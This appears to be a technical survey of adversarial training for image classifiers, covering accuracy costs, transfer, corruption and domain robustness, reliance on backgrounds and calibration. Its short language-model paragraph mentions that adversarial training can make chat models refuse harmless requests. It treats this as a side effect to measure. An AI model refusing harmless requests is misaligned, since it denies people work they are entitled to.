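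Adversarial training with a small perturbation budget lowers clean accuracy only modestly. At 1/255, it lowered ResNet-18's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by two points and raised its accuracy under a PGD attack of that size from 57.9% to 86.8%. The wider network lost less clean accuracy than the narrower one on both CIFAR datasets but more on Tiny-ImageNet, so extra width doesn't reliably reduce the drop. The dataset affects the drop more than width does. CIFAR-100 had the largest drop in points, although ResNet-18's error rate rose only 1.8-fold there, compared with 3.2-fold on CIFAR-10.

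For a wider view, Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared the 186 robust models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard, with the published accuracies of ordinary models. About half of the architecture matches are approximate. For models with an exact match, the average losses were:

- 7.9 points on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 (41 models)
- 4.0 points on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 (9 models)
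- 14.0 points on CIFAR-100 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 (10 models)
- 8.5 points on ImageNet at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 (30 models)

These comparisons are looser than true matched pairs, because the ordinary accuracies come from other people's training recipes and some of the robust models were trained on extra data. For many ImageNet architectures, Bunzel used the originally published weights rather than the later, improved ones, which probably makes the accuracy loss look smaller than it is. Matching the architecture still matters a lot. The same 30 ImageNet models trail the best ordinary model of any architecture by 17.9 points, so about half of that gap is not due to adversarial training.

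All of these figures are averages over classes, and Cresswell lists larger accuracy gaps between classes among the side effects. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so an average loss of 11 points could mean 11 points in every class, or 5 points in eight classes and 35 in the other two. Classes that resemble each other, such as cats and dogs, are the most likely to have large losses, since more of their images probably lie near a decision boundary. Anyone who relies on a particular class should measure its accuracy separately.

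### How much of the loss is avoidable

If a better training method raises both clean and robust accuracy on the same network and data, some of the usual loss was avoidable. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) found a small improvement of this kind. They studied training images that the network classifies correctly but misclassifies under an attack with only a tenth of the usual budget. Weakening the attack on these boundary images during training hardly changed the network's robustness and could raise its clean accuracy. Weakening the attack on all the other images made the network much less robust.

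Their method has two parts. It attacks boundary images with a fixed fraction of the budget, and it adds a consistency term to the loss:

1. Make two randomly altered copies of a training image.
2. Attack each copy.
3. Blend the two attacked copies into one image.
4. Train the network so that its prediction for the blend matches the same blend of its predictions for the two unattacked copies.

They tested the result with AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks that is usually harder to withstand than PGD. The table shows averages over three runs, in percent:

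| Dataset and network | Clean, plain adversarial training | Clean, new method | Robust, plain adversarial training | Robust, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 82.9 | 83.7 | 46.7 | 47.9 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 87.5 | 87.5 | 51.0 | 51.8 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 56.6 | 58.5 | 25.0 | 25.7 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | 60.0 | 59.9 | 27.3 | 27.8 |

Robust accuracy rose in all four cases, but clean accuracy rose noticeably only for ResNet-18. The gains in clean accuracy are small compared with the original drop. If we take the 95.1% that Hou and Liu got from an ordinary ResNet-18 as a rough reference, plain adversarial training lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 12 points, and the new method recovered less than one.

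Hou and Liu report an apparently far larger improvement, but their network takes the attack budget as an extra input. Their ResNet-18 reached 93.9% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 45.2% under a 20-step PGD attack at 8/255. (A version trained on fewer clean images reached 92.1% and 43.5%.) A small added module converts the budget into a scale and an offset for each channel of the network's internal features, which increases the number of parameters by 4.6%. To get the headline figures, Hou and Liu set the budget input to zero for clean images and to 8/255 for attacked ones, which is information a real attacker would not supply.

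With the setting held constant, most of the improvement disappears:

| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training at 8/255 | 84.1% | 43.1% |
| Conditional network, always told 0 | 93.9% | 11.7% |
| Conditional network, always told 8/255 | 87.4% | 45.2% |

Under AutoAttack at 8/255, the conditional network scored 25.3%, compared with 31.3% for plain adversarial training, even though the last row appears to show a useful gain on both measures. With WideResNet-28-10 the difference was larger, 24.5% against 37.5%. The 20-point drop between PGD and AutoAttack suggests that some of the ResNet-18's apparent robustness came from PGD failing to find successful attacks. Under AutoAttack at 1/255, the conditional network slightly outperformed the best plain network.

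The baseline is also rather weak, so the gain over it is poor evidence that the loss of clean accuracy is avoidable. Wang, Ye and colleagues got 46.7% under AutoAttack from plain adversarial training of a ResNet-18 at the same budget, 15 points more than Hou and Liu got. Part of the difference may be that Wang, Ye and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy.

Adversarially training only a small fraction of a pretrained network's weights might preserve more of its clean accuracy. In *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, Wang, Ding and Wang (2026) ran one epoch of adversarial training to find the weights with the largest gradients, then trained only the top 5% and left the rest at their pretrained values. This gave ViT-B, an image transformer pretrained on ImageNet, higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 than adversarial training of every weight,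 under all four attacks they tried. It also outperformed LoRA, a common method that trains small added matrices, by 3.0 points in clean accuracy and 2.8 points in accuracy under PGD.

They interpret the selected weights as the ones that matter for robustness, and tested this by setting them to zero in a network they had already trained adversarially:

| Weights set to zero | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
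|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 43.6% |
| Random 5% | 81.8% | 39.5% |
| 5% with the largest adversarial gradients | 29.8% | 3.7% |

The removal reduced robust accuracy proportionally more than clean accuracy. Robust accuracy was about half of clean accuracy in the intact network, but only about an eighth of it after the removal. Clean accuracy also fell by 55 points, so the same weights are essential for ordinary classification. This is evidence against the idea that robustness is located in a separate part of the network that one could adjust without affecting anything else.

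### What accounts for progress on the leaderboard

On the RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-10, the top entry has nearly the same clean accuracy as the ordinary network listed for comparison, but it is much larger and its training included 300 million synthetic images. The top entry, a WideResNet-94-16, has 93.7% clean accuracy and 73.7% robust accuracy at 8/255, while the ordinary network, a WideResNet-28-10, has 94.8% clean accuracy. The leaderboard has also had little recent competition, since Bunzel notes that its newest model dates from 2024.

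Comparing entries that share an architecture or a training method gives a rough idea of where the gains come from:

| What changes | What stays the same | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method: the 2018 version of PGD training, then a 2022 augmentation method | WideResNet-34-10, no added images | 87.1% → 88.7% | 44.0% → 57.8% |
| Size: PreActResNet-18, then WideResNet-70-16 | One 2021 method, 1 million synthetic images | 83.5% → 88.5% | 56.7% → 64.2% |
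| Data: 1 million synthetic images, then 20 million from a better generator | WideResNet-28-10, though the recipes also differ | 87.3% → 92.4% | 60.7% → 67.3% |

Better methods have mainly improved robustness, while larger networks and better data have also improved clean accuracy. The benefit of size levels off. Clean accuracy stayed at 88.5% when the network grew from WideResNet-70-16 to the deeper WideResNet-106-16. The quality of the synthetic images seems to matter more than their number. A WideResNet-28-10 trained on 100 million images from an earlier project reached 87.5% clean accuracy, five points less than the same network trained on 20 million better images. This fits the theoretical argument that a shortage of data causes much of the loss in clean accuracy.

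One RobustBench entry, trained with 10 million synthetic images, has 93.7% clean and 63.9% robust accuracy. Its clean accuracy is within 1.1 points of the ordinary network listed for the same architecture, but the two aren't a matched pair because only the robust network had extra images. In a self-training experiment by Raghunathan and colleagues, where both networks had the same extra images, the ordinary one was still well ahead in clean accuracy.

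Progress on CIFAR-100 has been much slower. The top RobustBench entry, a WideResNet-70-16 trained with 50 million synthetic images, has a clean accuracy of 75.2%. Hou and Liu reached about the same accuracy with an ordinary ResNet-18, a far smaller network, and no extra images.

### Transfer to other tasks

In transfer learning, an engineer trains a network on a large dataset and then adapts it to another task. In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found that adversarially trained networks transferred better than standard ones on most of the tasks they tried. This was unexpected because adversarial training tends to lower ImageNet accuracy, and earlier work had found that networks with higher ImageNet accuracy tend to transfer better.

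They trained four architectures on ImageNet, both normally and adversarially at a range of ℓ2 budgets: ResNet-18, ResNet-50, and versions of ResNet-50 that were two and four times as wide. They then adapted each network to 12 classification tasks in two ways. In fixed-feature transfer, they froze the network and trained only a linear classifier on the outputs of its second-to-last layer. In full-network transfer, they continued training all the weights on the new task. The table gives average accuracy over ten runs, in percent:

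| Task | Fixed-feature, ordinary | Fixed-feature, robust | Full-network, ordinary | Full-network, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 38.5 | 44.2 | 86.2 | 86.3 |
| Birdsnap (bird species) | 48.4 | 50.8 | 75.9 | 76.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 81.3 | 95.5 | 97.7 | 98.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.1 | 81.2 | 86.2 | 89.2 |
| Caltech-101 (objects) | 90.0 | 92.5 | 94.9 | 95.7 |
| Caltech-256 (objects) | 82.9 | 85.2 | 86.5 | 87.9 |
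| Cars | 44.5 | 51.4 | 91.4 | 91.4 |
| DTD (textures) | 70.3 | 70.4 | 76.1 | 77.1 |
| Flowers | 91.8 | 92.1 | 97.1 | 96.9 |
| Food | 65.7 | 69.3 | 88.6 | 89.1 |
| Pets | 91.9 | 92.1 | 94.4 | 94.4 |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 56.0 | 58.8 | 63.9 | 65.0 |

The robust networks scored an average of 5.2 points higher in fixed-feature transfer, although the two CIFAR tasks accounted for more than half of the total gain. In full-network transfer, they averaged only 0.8 points higher, with a statistically significant advantage on eight tasks and no clear difference on the other four. They were also better starting points for object detection and for instance segmentation, which outlines each object in an image.

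These figures are limited evidence about matched pairs because Salman and colleagues chose the best architecture separately for each entry, and the best budget for each robust one. To guard against budgets that did well by chance, they used separate runs for selection and measurement. They also compared networks of the same architecture, and again found that the robust ones generally provided better features. In one such pair, adversarial training with a budget of 3 lowered ImageNet accuracy from 73.7% to 56.8%, but raised CIFAR-10 accuracy after full-network transfer from 96.1% to 97.3%.

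Salman and colleagues propose that ImageNet accuracy and robustness each improve transfer, and that adversarial training raises robustness but lowers accuracy. If so, accuracy should predict transfer well among networks with the same robustness. They adversarially trained six architectures at a budget of 3, and ImageNet accuracy explained 97% of the variation in CIFAR-10 transfer accuracy, compared with 79% when the same architectures were trained normally. This supports the proposal, but six networks are a small sample.

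As ResNet-50 became wider, the transfer accuracy of the ordinary versions levelled off or fell, while that of the robust versions kept rising. The advantage of robustness may therefore depend on model size, and comparing a matched pair of narrow networks could understate it.

The best budget also varied widely between tasks. It was 3 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for CIFAR-100, but roughly ten times smaller for most others. Salman and colleagues suspected that the level of detail in the images explains this. A network trained to ignore changes smaller than ε will miss any difference between classes that is smaller than ε. CIFAR images are only 32 pixels wide, so enlarging them to ImageNet size spreads each original pixel over several new ones and makes the differences between classes larger. To check this, they shrank every task's images to 32 pixels and enlarged them again. The relation between budget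 and transfer accuracy then looked almost the same for all tasks as it had for CIFAR. The very large gains on CIFAR may therefore have a lot to do with image resolution, and be weaker evidence of how useful robust features are in general.

Researchers still don't know why robust features transfer well. One hypothesis, which Salman and colleagues take from earlier work by Engstrom and colleagues, is that adversarial training makes a network ignore changes that people also ignore, so its features become more like those that people use. Networks trained on images with altered textures, so that they rely less on texture, transferred worse than the robust networks on every dataset in the comparison. This makes it less likely that training a network to ignore just any kind of change would help as much, but it doesn't separate robustness from the other effects of adversarial training.

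Salman and colleagues report that concurrent work by Utrera and colleagues reached similar conclusions. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) is a larger and more recent benchmark that covers 40 pretrained networks and six datasets, with three ways of adapting each network. Robust pretraining was clearly best when fine-tuning was limited, for instance to the last layer or to five epochs. When the whole network was trained for 50 epochs, ordinary supervised pretraining on large datasets often did best, and robust pretraining brought limited benefits in larger architectures. The benchmark doesn't directly test the claim about ordinary transfer, because its fine-tuning was itself adversarial and its scores included accuracy under attack. As in the earlier results, though, robust pretraining helped most when the pretrained features had to be used with little change.

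### Language models

Adversarial training can lower a language model's performance on ordinary tasks or make a chat model refuse harmless requests. Hou and Liu provide a small example of the first effect, using BERT, an early language model, to sort news stories into topics. The attack replaces words with similar ones, and its budget limits how far the replacements may differ from the originals. Ordinary training gave 94.2% clean accuracy and 7.9% under the strongest attack, while adversarial training at the largest budget gave 93.1% and 23.3%. Training at a moderate budget left clean accuracy essentially unchanged, at 94.5%. Clean accuracy therefore fell by about one point at most, though the gain in robustness was also modest. This test doesn't measure over-refusal, because a topic classifier can't refuse a request. Measuring that requires giving the same harmless requests to one chat model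 before and after adversarial training, and counting refusals separately from wrong answers.

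## Performance under distribution shift

Adversarial training helps under only some kinds of distribution shift, although the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes it as a way to improve generalization to unfamiliar data. With a small attack budget, it can make a network much more accurate on corrupted images. But it tends to make networks rely more on backgrounds, and it usually lowers accuracy in domains absent from the training data.

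### Absolute and relative comparisons

An absolute comparison ranks models by their accuracy on the shifted data, while a relative comparison ranks them by how much of their clean accuracy they lose. Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy, so an adversarially trained model can lose less than a standard model and still be less accurate on the shifted data.

Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, provide an example. They trained networks to detect tumours in tissue images from several hospitals and tested them on images from another one:

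| Training | Accuracy, training hospitals | Accuracy, new hospital | Drop (points) | Share of accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.5% | 93.6% | 3.9 | 96.0% |
| TRADES | 93.6% | 90.5% | 3.1 | 96.7% |

The TRADES network looks better on a relative comparison and three points worse on an absolute one, but accuracy at the new hospital varied by about two points between runs, so neither difference is reliable. On a relative comparison, even a model that gives every image the same label looks robust, because it loses no accuracy under any corruption. Taori and colleagues use "relative robustness" for what this report calls an absolute comparison.

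### Corruptions

Early studies disagreed about whether adversarial training helps with noise, blur and similar corruptions. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021) report that those studies used robust models published by others and never adjusted the attack budget. Kireev and colleagues instead trained ResNet-18 networks at seven ℓ∞ budgets from 0.1/255 to 16/255 and eight ℓ2 budgets from 0.01 to 1, all with the same training schedule and weight decay. They tested the networks on CIFAR-10-C, which applies 15 corruptions at five levels of severity to the CIFAR-10 test images.

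The usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 gave 73.8% accuracy on corrupted images, slightly below the ordinary network's 74.6%. A budget of 1/255 gave 82.7%. The ℓ2 series has the same shape, as these absolute accuracies show, in percent:

| Corruption | Ordinary | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 47.1 | 59.6 | 83.4 | 83.8 | 78.4 |
| Glass blur | 56.6 | 62.7 | 77.2 | 81.5 | 76.7 |
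| JPEG compression | 79.3 | 86.0 | 90.2 | 86.7 | 81.5 |
| Frost | 80.6 | 84.4 | 86.9 | 79.7 | 71.5 |
| Brightness | 93.3 | 93.2 | 92.0 | 85.4 | 79.0 |
| Fog | 88.5 | 86.7 | 77.5 | 61.5 | 54.1 |
| Contrast | 76.4 | 72.3 | 63.5 | 50.5 | 44.0 |
| Average of all 15 | 74.6 | 78.2 | 83.4 | 79.4 | 73.7 |

Small budgets do best on corrupted images because they reduce the accuracy lost to corruption while lowering clean accuracy only slightly. With ordinary training, clean accuracy was 95.1% and corruption lowered it by 20.5 points. At an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255, clean accuracy was only 1.8 points lower, and the loss from corruption fell to 10.6 points. At 8/255, the ResNet-18 of Hou and Liu had 84.1% clean accuracy, so if the networks of Kireev and colleagues were similar, they lost about 10 points to corruption. On that estimate, raising the budget from 1/255 to 8/255 hardly reduced the loss from corruption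 but lowered clean accuracy a great deal. The two budgets are therefore about equal when compared by the loss from corruption, but accuracy on corrupted images is about nine points higher at 1/255.

Adversarial training with a budget of 0.1 helps even though most of these corruptions move an image by an ℓ2 distance of between 1 and 13. For noise, this is because little of the movement is toward a decision boundary. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 per pixel value moves a CIFAR-10 image by about 2.8 in total, but spreads this over 3,072 directions. Along the one direction that leads straight to a decision boundary, the image typically moves by only 0.05. If the boundary is flat and 0.05 away, the noise moves the image across it 16% of the time. If adversarial training pushes the boundary out to 0.1, this falls to 2%. Kireev and colleagues suggest that something similar happens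 with other corruptions, which are more varied than random noise.

At ε = 0.1, accuracy rose for 12 of the 15 corruptions, and the three types of noise contributed about two thirds of the net gain. Accuracy fell for fog and contrast, and slightly for brightness. The losses on fog and contrast were already visible at the smallest budget and grew steadily as the budget increased. One possible reason is that both corruptions shrink the differences between neighbouring pixels, and adversarial training makes a network insensitive to small differences. None of these studies has tested that explanation. Average accuracy over the 15 corruptions is a poor predictor of a network's accuracy in fog.

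The gains were much smaller on ImageNet-100, which contains a hundred of the ImageNet classes at full resolution. The table gives absolute accuracy in percent at the best budget for each method:

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, corrupted | ImageNet-100, clean | ImageNet-100, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.1 | 74.6 | 86.6 | 47.5 |
| ℓ∞ adversarial | 93.3 | 82.7 | 86.5 | 47.7 |
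| ℓ2 adversarial | 93.6 | 83.4 | 86.3 | 48.4 |
| Perceptual adversarial | 93.1 | 84.1 | 86.5 | 48.8 |

On ImageNet-100, ℓ2 training lowered accuracy by 0.8 points at the mildest level of corruption and raised it by 2.5 points at the most severe. On CIFAR-10, ℓ2 training raised a wider network's accuracy from 75.6% to 85.5%, about the same gain as for ResNet-18.

Kireev and colleagues chose each budget by its accuracy on the same corruptions they report, which could exaggerate the gains. They repeated the choice with four other corruptions and got the same budgets in every case but one, where the final accuracy did not change. Choosing budgets on the reported corruptions therefore probably matters little on CIFAR-10. The dose series also gave better calibration on corrupted CIFAR-10 images.

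The last row of the table comes from a variant that limits the attack by a perceptual distance. This distance compares two images by the activations they produce inside a network, which tracks the severity of most corruptions better than pixel distance does. Finding the worst image within a given perceptual distance is slow, because the distance is itself a neural network. Kireev and colleagues avoid this by attacking the activations directly:

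1. Run the training image through the network.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input and the activations of several layers.
3. Take one step along each gradient, with a separate ℓ2 limit for each layer.
4. Train on the result, whether or not any real image could produce those activations.

The method took 1.8 hours on CIFAR-10, compared with 9.4 for an earlier perceptual method and 0.8 for ordinary training. It outperformed ℓ2 training by 0.7 points on corrupted CIFAR-10 images and by 0.4 on ImageNet-100.

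Other training methods can produce these gains, and some produce larger ones. AugMix, which trains on blends of ordinary image alterations, reached 86.6% accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images and 52.3% on corrupted ImageNet-100 images, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. Adding Gaussian noise to half of the training images gave 85.0% and 55.2%, but the comparison is unfair because Gaussian noise is also one of the test corruptions. Combining the perceptual method with AugMix gave 88.5% and 54.8%, so adversarial training adds some benefit that AugMix alone lacks.

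### Other changes in images

Improvements on corruptions barely carried over to three other tests: the hard photographs of ImageNet-A, the paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet-R, and Stylized ImageNet, which replaces the textures of photographs. Kireev and colleagues used the classes that overlap with ImageNet-100 and measured absolute accuracy, in percent:

| Training | ImageNet-100-A | ImageNet-100-R | Stylized ImageNet-100 |
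|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.9 | 33.2 | 16.6 |
| ℓ∞ adversarial | 5.0 | 33.2 | 18.1 |
| ℓ2 adversarial | 5.5 | 33.2 | 17.7 |
| Perceptual adversarial | 6.3 | 33.1 | 17.7 |

The perceptual variant changed accuracy by +0.4, −0.1 and +1.1 points. The 0.4-point gain, on ImageNet-A, is almost certainly noise. ImageNet-A has 7,500 images in 200 classes, so if a tenth of its classes overlap with ImageNet-100, 0.4 points is about three images out of 750. Plain ℓ2 and ℓ∞ training lowered accuracy on ImageNet-A. All three methods improved accuracy on only one test, the altered textures. This fits Taori and colleagues' finding that robustness to artificial changes seldom brings robustness to natural ones.

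### Why adversarial training can increase reliance on spurious cues

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, show that a robust network can rely on spurious cues such as backgrounds. They start with linear regression, where the target depends only on core features and noise. The other, spurious features correlate with the core features but add no information about the target once the core features are known.

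With weights θ, an attacker with budget ε can move the prediction by up to ε‖θ‖_q, where ‖·‖_q is the dual of the attack norm. The attacker always pushes the prediction further from the target, so an error of size |r| becomes |r| + ε‖θ‖_q. If ordinary errors have standard deviation σ, the average squared error under attack is

(1 − 2/π)·σ² + (√(2/π)·σ + ε‖θ‖_q)²

Training therefore balances a small σ, which favours the core features, against small weights as measured by the dual norm.

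A two-feature example shows how the norm matters. Suppose the target equals a core feature with variance 1, and a spurious feature happens to be an exact copy of it in the training data. The weights (1, 0) and (½, ½) then fit equally well, and only the dual norm distinguishes them:

| Attack norm | Dual norm | Core only, (1, 0) | Both features, (½, ½) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | Largest weight | 1 | 0.5 |
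| ℓ2 | Straight-line length | 1 | 0.71 |
| ℓ∞ | Sum of absolute weights | 1 | 1 |

Under ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, splitting the weight between the core and spurious features reduces the damage, because the attacker has to divide the budget between them. Splitting brings no benefit under an ℓ∞ attack, which can change both features by the full amount. If the spurious feature is three times as large as the core one, a weight of ⅓ on it contributes as much to the prediction as a weight of 1 on the core feature, and ℓ∞ training favors using the spurious feature alone.

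Splitting the weight between the feature and its copy increases error once the two are no longer correlated. If the copy becomes an independent variable with the same variance, the weights (½, ½) give an average squared error of 0.5, while (1, 0) still gives zero. In practice the copy is imperfect, so using it raises σ a little, and training relies on it more as ε grows. Moayeri and colleagues found this pattern when they solved a five-feature version numerically for ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks. For ℓ∞ attacks, it appeared only after they scaled up the spurious features.

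The derivation assumes unlimited data and features that are either wholly core or wholly spurious. A background fits the second assumption reasonably well because it occupies different pixels from the object, but the object's colour does not fit it.

### Backgrounds in matched image models

Moayeri and colleagues tested the theory on ImageNet networks that Salman and colleagues had released. They compared 20 adversarially trained networks with ordinary ones of the same architecture. The 20 were ResNet-18s and ResNet-50s, with each architecture trained at five ℓ2 budgets and five ℓ∞ budgets.

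One test used ImageNet images whose backgrounds were replaced with backgrounds from either the same class or a random class. The difference in accuracy between the two measures a network's reliance on backgrounds. This gap was larger than in ordinarily trained networks for nine of the ten ℓ2-trained networks, but for only five of the ten ℓ∞-trained ones. When the backgrounds came from random classes, ResNet-50 lost 9.7% of its same-class accuracy with ordinary training and 18.9% with ℓ2 training at ε = 5. These results are relative and don't show how accurate each network remained on images with misleading backgrounds.

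A second test used Waterbirds, in which 95% of the training images show land birds on land or water birds on water. Moayeri and colleagues trained a new linear layer on top of each frozen network and compared accuracy on usual and unusual backgrounds. All ten ℓ2 networks and six of the ten ℓ∞ networks had a larger gap than their ordinary counterparts. In both tests, the gap grew almost steadily with the perturbation budget.

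Moayeri and colleagues also added noise to either the object or the background and compared the drops in accuracy. As the ℓ2 budget rose, networks became less sensitive to the object relative to the background, in both a ten-class task and the full thousand-class task. With ℓ∞ training, this happened only in the ten-class task. They suggest that backgrounds are a weaker cue when there are a thousand classes, so an ℓ∞ attacker can override them with a small change. That would match the theory, but they did not measure how strong the cue was.

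Lower accuracy could also explain these results. *Corner Cases* (2025) mentions earlier work in which more accurate models relied less on backgrounds, and adversarial training had reduced the accuracy of ResNet-50 from 75.8% to 56.1% at the largest ℓ2 budget. The difference between norms suggests that lower accuracy is not the only cause. The ℓ∞ networks showed the reliance on backgrounds less consistently than the ℓ2 networks, even though the two series had similar clean accuracy at most steps and the ℓ∞ accuracy was even lower at the largest budget, at 54.5%.

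Moayeri and colleagues make a less convincing comparison. They divided accuracy on shifted images by clean accuracy. For corrupted images, the ratio was about the same in ordinary and robust networks, so accuracy on them fell in proportion to clean accuracy. On ObjectNet, a set of household objects photographed in unusual positions and settings, the ratio was lower for robust networks. They attribute this to broken spurious correlations. But on a hard test, the ratio can be lower simply because clean accuracy is lower. If every ordinary model scored 40 points lower on a test than on clean images, a model with 76% clean accuracy would keep 47% of it, while a model with 56% would keep only 29%. ObjectNet also changes the viewpoint and rotation of objects, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of backgrounds.

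Moayeri and colleagues also found that, conversely, a spurious cue made networks more robust. They trained ordinary networks on CIFAR-10 images tinted so that the colour usually indicated which half of the classes an image belonged to. When the test images kept the tint, networks trained with a stronger correlation between tint and class were more accurate under attack, and this gain was up to four times that in clean accuracy. The tint raised one colour channel by 0.25, about eight times the standard ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, so an attacker with that budget could hardly erase it.

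### When ℓ∞ training helps

Some of the ℓ∞ networks relied less on backgrounds than ordinary ones did, which the regression theory doesn't explain. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, found conditions under which this can happen. They study a classification problem with two normally distributed features. The core feature always agrees with the label, while the spurious one agrees with probability ζ in the training data and half the time in the test data. To make the mathematics tractable, they replace adversarial training with two stages:

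1. Train a linear classifier on clean data.
2. Attack the training data once, using that classifier.
3. Train a second classifier on the attacked data.

They measure absolute accuracy on the balanced test data. The results confirm that training against ℓ2 attacks lowered accuracy, as did training against ℓ∞ attacks when the spurious feature was strong and easy to separate. But training against ℓ∞ attacks improved accuracy when the spurious correlation was only moderate, and when it was strong but the core feature was easier to separate than the spurious one.

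Both situations can be explained by how much of each feature's signal an attack removes. An ℓ∞ attack shifts every feature by the same amount, so it removes a larger proportion of a weak signal. Suppose the core feature has an average signal of 1. A spurious feature of the same size that agrees with the label 60% of the time has an average signal of only 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. An attack of 0.1 removes a tenth of the first signal and half of the second, so the new classifier relies more on the core feature. If the spurious signal were larger, the same attack would make the classifier rely more on the spurious feature. An ℓ2 attack mostly shifts the features with large weights, so it weakens whichever feature the first classifier relied on most.

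Wang and colleagues checked their results on synthetic data, where ordinary step-by-step adversarial training behaved like the two-stage version. They did not test image networks, because there is no known way to measure how separable a background is from an object. Their conditions could account for the mixed ℓ∞ results on backgrounds, but this is still a guess.

### Unseen domains

In domain generalization, a network trains on several domains, such as photographs, paintings and cartoons, and then faces another, such as sketches, with no further training. Alhamoud and colleagues tested whether robustness itself survives this change. They started from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and trained it on each set of domains, either normally or on an equal mix of clean and attacked images at an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255. The table gives absolute accuracy in percent, averaged over four runs, with robust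 accuracy under AutoAttack:

| Dataset | Clean, unseen domain, ordinary | Clean, unseen domain, adversarial | Robust, training domains, adversarial | Robust, unseen domain, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS (photographs, art, cartoons, sketches) | 80.2 | 75.3 | 76.0 | 56.7 |
| OfficeHome (everyday objects) | 58.9 | 52.2 | 52.3 | 34.0 |
| VLCS (four photo collections) | 74.6 | 69.2 | 58.8 | 47.1 |
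| TerraIncognita (wildlife cameras) | 44.1 | 27.5 | 52.9 | 4.0 |

Alhamoud and colleagues conclude that robustness generalizes to unseen domains. This fits the first three datasets, where ordinary networks had almost no robust accuracy in any domain, but not TerraIncognita. On TerraIncognita, the adversarially trained network withstood attack on about three quarters of the images it classified correctly in the training domains, but only about a seventh in the unseen one. The drop in robust accuracy therefore reflects much more than lower clean accuracy. On all four datasets, TRADES gave higher robust accuracy than plain adversarial training in both the training domains and the unseen one.

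Adversarial training reduced clean accuracy in the unseen domain on every dataset, and by more than in the training domains. On PACS, for instance, accuracy fell by 5.0 points in the unseen domain and 1.9 in the training domains. Adversarial training therefore made generalization worse here in both absolute and relative terms. In the transfer experiments of Salman and colleagues, by contrast, robust networks usually did better, but only after further training on the new task.

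There is also a theoretical reason to expect adversarial training to help. Invariant risk minimization is a method for finding features on which the same classifier works best in every training domain. Xin, Wang and colleagues (2022) point out in *On the Connection between Invariant Learning and Adversarial Training for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that its practical version penalizes a gradient of the loss, as adversarial training does when the budget is small. But adversarial training penalizes the gradient for each image separately, while the invariant method first averages it over each domain.

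Averaging gradients and then measuring the size of the result can give a different answer from averaging their sizes. If two images have gradients of (1, 0) and (−1, 0), the average size is 1, but the average gradient is zero. Averaging the gradients first removes whatever is specific to individual images and leaves what a whole domain has in common, often the background. Xin and colleagues therefore proposed domain-wise adversarial training, which finds a single change that raises the average loss over a domain and adds it to every image there. They prove that the penalty in the invariant method is the square of a reweighted version of the domain-wise penalty, up to terms from the network's biases.

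They then compared the methods by absolute accuracy in unseen domains, in percent:

| Training | Coloured digits | NICO (objects in varied contexts) | PACS | TerraIncognita |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.5 | 72.1 | 81.5 | 42.6 |
| Adversarial, per image | 57.9 | 70.5 | 82.0 | 42.6 |
| Adversarial, per domain | 68.4 | 72.6 | 82.0 | 42.7 |
| Invariant risk minimization | 70.2 | 73.3 | 81.1 | 42.0 |

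Per-image adversarial training did slightly worse than ordinary training on the first two datasets, which contain cues whose correlation with the label changes. The domain-wise version gained ten points on the coloured digits, an artificial task in which colour is the misleading cue. Its gains on the other three datasets were 0.5 points or less, well within the variation between runs on NICO and TerraIncognita.

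Per-image adversarial training did not reduce accuracy on PACS or TerraIncognita here, whereas Alhamoud and colleagues found losses of 5 and 17 points, respectively. The two groups used different networks and settings, but the results may differ mainly because of the size of the attack. On NICO, Xin and colleagues got the best domain-wise results with an ℓ2 limit of at most 0.1, and accuracy fell at larger limits. An ℓ∞ budget of 2/255 on an image 224 pixels wide allows a change with an ℓ2 length of about 3, far above 0.1.

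## Calibration in matched pairs and dose series

Adversarial training makes image classifiers less confident in their mistakes, but it doesn't reliably make them better calibrated. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images it lowers the expected calibration error (ECE), largely because the network makes fewer mistakes on those images. On clean images, the two largest reported improvements are measured against baseline ECEs too high for ordinary overconfidence to produce, and other comparisons suggest that adversarial training makes calibration slightly worse.

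### Confidence in right and wrong predictions

*Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues, 2022) contains the largest set of matched comparisons. It compares each of 71 robust networks from RobustBench with an ordinary network of the same architecture. The comparisons use clean images, images attacked with PGD, and images attacked with Square, which needs no gradients and tries random changes until the label flips.

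Overconfidence here means a network's average confidence when it is wrong, and underconfidence means how far its average confidence falls short of 100% when it is right. The robust networks were consistently less overconfident on clean, attacked and corrupted images. Theory predicts a difference in this direction when many inputs lie near a decision boundary.

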